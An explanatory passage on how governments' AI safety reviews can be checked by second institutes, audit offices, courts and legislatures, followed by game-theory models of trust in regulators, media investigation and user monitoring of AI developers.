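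The government has some reason to keep its test questions private, since developers could train their models on published ones. But it could still publish what it tests for, how it scores the answers and what result would worry it. If it publishes none of this, the hospital learns about as much from "the government reviewed the model" as from "the developer tested the model".

A second institute can repeat the first one's tests. The British and American AI safety institutes jointly examined a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. Agreement between governments with different interests is more convincing than either verdict alone, unless both used the same flawed test. It would be more convincing still if the second institute repeated the tests without having seen the first one's result.

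Audit offices, such as Britain's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office, investigate how public bodies spend money and whether they do what they claim. An audit office could find that an institute tested four models after saying it had tested ten, or that a minister's staff rewrote a conclusion. It would need outside experts to judge whether the institute had missed a dangerous ability in a model.

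Courts are a better check on a regulator's claim that a developer broke the rules than on its claim that a model is safe. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General has to bring a civil action to collect a penalty, and a developer fined by the European Commission can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company that believes a regulator has wrongly accused it has the money and the motive to contest the claim in court. If a regulator wrongly clears a model, the company has no reason to object, and the people who might be harmed don't yet know that it will affect them.

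Legislatures can demand documents that nobody else can obtain, but they often do so too late. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration let the other 737 MAXs keep flying. The agency had estimated in its own analysis that, without a fix, the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second aircraft crashed in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346. The public learned of the estimate that December, at a congressional committee hearing.

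From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature each year on the AI incidents it has reviewed, with the details combined and names removed. Legislators will be able to ask why the total rose or fell, but outsiders cannot check it because the original reports are confidential. The Office or the Attorney General may, however, pass individual reports to the legislature.

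### Models of trust in regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models what happens if regulators act in their own interest. In its game, a user, a developer and a regulator meet at random. The user decides whether to adopt an AI system, the developer whether to pay extra to make it safe, and the regulator whether to pay for enforcing the rules. Players don't need to calculate their best choice, because over many rounds they tend to copy others in the same role who are doing better.

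In one set of their figures, safe development and enforcement each cost 0.5. The regulator receives 4 in funding whenever a user adopts the system. A regulator that enforces the rules always catches an unsafe developer, fines it 1.5 and spends another 0.5 doing so. The table, calculated from their formulas, gives the regulator's gain from enforcing the rules rather than doing nothing, when every user is willing to adopt. The last two rows include a reward of 2 for each unsafe developer caught.

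| What the regulator's income depends on | Every developer is safe | Half are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption alone | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Adoption, plus the reward | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Adoption only where the regulator enforces, plus the reward | +3.5 | +4.25 |

If a regulator's funding depends only on AI adoption, the regulator always does better by not enforcing the rules, however large the fine for developers. Developers then stop paying for safety. Users avoid AI if unsafe systems harm them, but keep using it if those systems are only less useful.

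The reward makes enforcement worthwhile only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. In some simulations this produces an endless cycle in which regulators enforce, developers become safe, regulators stop enforcing because there is nobody to catch, and unsafe development returns. A laboratory paid for exposing lies has the same problem once everyone is honest. Alalawi and colleagues also list as stable an outcome in which users trust, developers are safe and no regulator enforces, even where unsafe AI harms users. This looks like a mistake, because by their own equations a developer could then save 0.5 by cutting corners and face no fine.

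The remedy in the last row is conditional trust, in which users see each regulator's record and adopt AI only where the regulator enforces the rules. A lax regulator then loses its 4 in funding, so regulators gain by enforcing the rules even when every developer is safe, and the cycle stops. At least a third of users must be willing to adopt on these terms, or the expected fine is too small to make safe development worthwhile. If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, it costs more than the funding it protects, and conditional trust no longer works by itself. Conditional trust can also reduce adoption where unsafe AI would still have benefited users.

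The model leaves out much of what makes AI hard to regulate. In the model, a regulator that enforces always finds the unsafe developer, so v is 1, and users learn the regulator's record accurately and at no cost. The regulator's funding also rises and falls with adoption. That might describe a private audit firm, or loosely an institute whose ministers want growth, but California's Attorney General does not lose income when a hospital declines to buy an AI system. Pressure on the Attorney General would have to come from voters instead.

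*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) examines where users get their information, adding journalists and other commentators who can either pay to investigate or guess. When users follow their advice, investigating is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance that a guess is wrong, multiplied by the sum of a commentator's gain from being right and loss from being wrong. For example, if the gain and loss are 2 each and a guess has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, investigating is worthwhile if it costs less than 1. Testing a frontier model costs a newspaper far more than calling the developer's press office, so guesses may be common.

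The outcome also depends on whether commentators investigate developers or regulators. If they investigate developers, users avoid unsafe systems directly, and regulators have less reason to enforce the rules. If they investigate regulators, users may still adopt an unsafe system under a strict regulator, which fines the developer but does not stop the sale. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that the media can act as soft regulation where official rules are missing, provided that good reporting is affordable and rewarded.

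In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), AI language models played the user, developer and regulator. Contrary to the mathematical model, conditional trust did not reliably help and sometimes weakened cooperation. How a language model plays a described role is poor evidence of what an official would do, but the result suggests that the benefit of conditional trust depends on how the players learn.

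The game in *Trust or Check?* (2026) has no regulators as players, and users do the checking. The same users and developers meet repeatedly, and users choose among five strategies that differ in when they adopt a system and how often they monitor its outputs. A hospital could follow such a strategy by having a senior nurse review every tenth patient sorted by an AI system, then fewer as months pass without a serious error. Stronger punishment for unsafe behaviour makes safe development advantageous in the long run, while weak enforcement lets unsafe developers survive.
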